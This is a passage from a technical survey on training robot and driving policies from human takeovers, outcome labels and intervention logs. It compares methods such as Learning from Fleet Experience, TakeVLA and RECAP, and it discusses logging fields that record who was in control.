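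### Collective Experience Learning: no more corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a stage called Collective Experience Learning, in which operators no longer correct the 96 robots. They only label each run's outcome, reset the scene and watch for safety. This stage therefore produces no corrections to label, and the absence of a takeover is uninformative.

The policy copies actions only from successful runs. Failed runs determine which successes it practises most:

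1. The software takes a clip of up to three seconds from just before the end of a failed run.
2. It compares the camera images and joint positions in the clip with those in every stored success, allowing for differences in speed.
3. It picks the ten successes with the closest matches and extends each matching segment by a second at both ends.
4. It raises the chance that training will draw on those segments. This extra priority fades as new failures arrive.

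Mean success over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. On the task that was hardest to scale, packing a phone and its accessories into a box, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3% with 96 robots. The researchers tested each policy in 120 trials without human help, on two robots that had supplied no training data.

These results show that corrections can stop at some point, but not that a fleet can do without them from the start. The earlier HG-DAgger stage, which relied on takeovers, had already more than doubled mean success. People also still had to label the runs and reset the scenes, and the 96 robots completed 9,834 runs in one day.

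In an ablation on the phone-packing task with 16 robots, success labels alone weren't enough to improve the policy. The full method raised performance from 79.2% to 86.7%, but copying all successes equally lowered it to 64.2%. One possible reason is that a successful run can include fumbles, and labeling the whole run a success counts them as good too.

The three-second clip, like the windows discussed earlier, can miss the mistake that caused a failure. If the shelf robot's carton fell at 26 seconds and the operator ended the run at 28, the clip would cover roughly 24.7 to 27.7 seconds and miss the bad grip at 20. Missing the grip would do less harm here than in Sirius or EIL, because the method never labels individual steps of a failed run. The extra practice would just go to the wrong part of the task.

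Corrections may also have reached their limit in this project. Six people who performed the five tasks by remote control succeeded in about 81% of trials, almost exactly the average of the policy trained on corrections. Copying people may not take a policy far beyond what those people can do. The match is looser on individual tasks, such as charging a phone, where people succeeded in about 72% of trials and the policy in 60%.

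As the number of robots grew, HG-DAgger's success rate levelled off on two tasks and fell on a third. The researchers suggest that operators may have been unable to supervise so many robots adequately. That would fit the problem of robots running unwatched for stretches of time, but the researchers didn't measure what the operators missed.

The new method also beat RECAP by an average of 11.5 percentage points, although RECAP received extra corrections. The comparison isn't a fair test of corrections, because the two methods differ in many other ways and RECAP had only one round of training.

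### Driving takeovers triggered by fixed rules

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Mistakes*, trained a driving policy called TakeVLA on takeovers in a simulator. The "operator" was a rule-based driving program that knew the exact position of everything in the scene. It took over for 2.5 seconds whenever one of three conditions held:

- The car was following another vehicle, the program would have slowed down, and the policy had failed to do so for 0.5 seconds.
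- The car would hit something within one second if everything kept its current velocity.
- The car was stuck in dense traffic because it had missed chances to change lane.

The intervention threshold was therefore the same every time, the program never looked away, and the reason for each takeover was known.

The policy writes a short sentence about what to do and why before it picks a path and speed. From the period after a takeover, it learns to copy the program's driving and to write a suitable sentence. In the second before a takeover, the program wasn't driving, so there is no correct action to copy, and Gao and colleagues train the policy only on a sentence they derive from the reason for the takeover. Before a likely collision, for example, the policy learns to write that it should stop now. This teaches it what to do instead, whereas Sirius would only leave those steps out.

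Uncorrected driving from further back gets no label and is not used in training. The original dataset supplies 80% of the training samples to preserve existing skills. A larger share of takeover data gave worse results, and training on takeover data alone gave the worst.

The last stage trains the policy by reinforcement learning on replayed two-second scenes from around the takeovers. The penalty grows with distance from the program's path and increases by 30 for a collision. Other road users follow their recorded movements, as in the simplest counterfactual replays.

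Gao and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time in the first round of training. The driving score combines progress along the route with traffic violations. Time to collision is an average over road users ahead, and a longer time is safer.

| Training, cumulative | Driving score | Success | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 84.79 | 64.84% | 7.23 s |
| Driving after takeovers | 86.22 | 68.52% | 7.56 s |
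| Sentences rewritten to fit the reason | 86.73 | 68.04% | 7.53 s |
| Sentences for the second before takeovers | 87.25 | 68.35% | 7.99 s |
| Reinforcement learning in replayed scenes | 87.79 | 68.81% | 8.16 s |

Learning from the corrections accounts for 3.7 of the 4.0 percentage points gained in success rate. The labels for the second before a takeover added only 0.3 points, equivalent to less than one of the 220 test routes, but they added 0.46 seconds to the time to collision, about half of the total gain. This is plausible, since corrections show how to escape trouble and the earlier labels train the car to avoid it. The table doesn't report variation between training runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

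After three rounds, the driving score reached 89.72 and the success rate 73.73%. The car's speed relative to other traffic hardly changed, so it didn't become safer just by driving slowly. Time to collision stopped improving after the first round. Gao and colleagues suspect this was because the program reacted to things outside the view of the policy's single front camera. The same confounding arises when an operator reacts to the sound of a glass cracking.

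A fleet with human drivers couldn't copy this method directly. It would first have to work out why each takeover happened, perhaps with a filter like DRARL's, and its drivers would not all step in at the same point.

### How much do the implicit labels contribute?

The table shows what each system does with the parts of a log. The entry for *Learning from Fleet Experience* covers only the stage after corrections stopped.

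| System | Robot's steps before a takeover | Human correction | Uncorrected stretch | Other signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECAP | Positive or negative, from the value function | Always positive | Positive or negative, from the value function | Success and time taken |
| Learning While Deploying | No special label | No special label | No special label | Reward of 1 for success |
| *Learning from Fleet Experience* | No takeovers | None | Example to copy if the run succeeded | Success or failure of the run |
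| TakeVLA | Sentence about what to do, for one second | Example to copy | Not used | Penalties for collisions and for leaving the program's path |

All four systems produced better policies, and three of them used interventions. But none treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot was behaving well, and only TakeVLA gives a special label to the steps before a takeover. Their success is therefore weak evidence for the two inferences that Sirius, EIL and RLIF rely on. It does support combining corrections, which provide actions to copy, with outcome labels, which are used to judge the robot's behaviour.

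To measure what implicit labels add, engineers would have to train several policies on the same log. One would use outcome labels with the operators' steps removed, and another would add the corrections. Others would also mark the steps before takeovers as bad or uncorrected stretches as good. TakeVLA's ablation comes closest, but it used simulation and takeovers far more consistent than any person's. For the robot arms, a fair comparison would also have to replace the removed human steps with an equal amount of other data, since a policy might get worse just from having less data.

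### Recording help and its purpose

Outcome labels have a weakness too, because an operator can change the outcome. Suppose a robot finishes 70 of 100 runs alone, operators rescue another 25, and 5 fail. If the log counts every completed run as a success, the success rate is 95%, but that measures the robot and its operators together. If the company then cuts supervision and operators rescue only 10 runs, the rate falls to 80% although the policy hasn't changed.

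This is why Gao and colleagues' survey *Physical AI* counts such rescued runs as assisted. They shouldn't count as failures either, so the log gives only a range for the robot's success rate without help, here 70% to 95%. Trials without help, like those in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, can narrow that range.

Marking assisted runs also helps in training, because engineers can still copy the operator's actions but decide separately how much credit to give the robot's earlier steps. *GAINS*, for example, uses a lower reward for a rescued run than for one the robot completes alone.

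The table fills in the survey's recommended log fields for the shelf episode, with invented details where the original log had none.

| Field | Entry for the shelf episode |
|---|---|
| Control authority | Policy to 24.0 s, operator to 30.0 s, policy to 60.0 s |
| Trigger | Operator saw the carton slipping |
| Proposed action | Policy would have kept lifting |
| Executed action | Operator lowered the carton and straightened it |
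| Purpose | Recover the task |
| Outcome | Shelf restocked, with help |

Purpose matters because operators take over for different reasons. If the operator had pulled the arm away to protect a customer's hand, the movement would have been correct but useless for teaching the robot to restock. A method that copies every correction, or labels every correction positive as RECAP does, would still train the robot on that movement. Gao and colleagues also recommend recording resets and why each run ended, so that a run stopped for safety isn't mistaken for one that finished.

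Some of these fields are easy to record because the software already tracks who is in control. Recording the proposed action takes more computing, because the policy has to keep running while a person drives. In the HG-DAgger stage of *Learning from Fleet Experience*, the software doesn't run the policy during takeovers, partly to make remote control easier. This doesn't harm HG-DAgger, but the same log can't be used later to train PVP, which needs the policy's proposed actions. The operator usually has to supply the trigger and the purpose, ideally right after the takeover.
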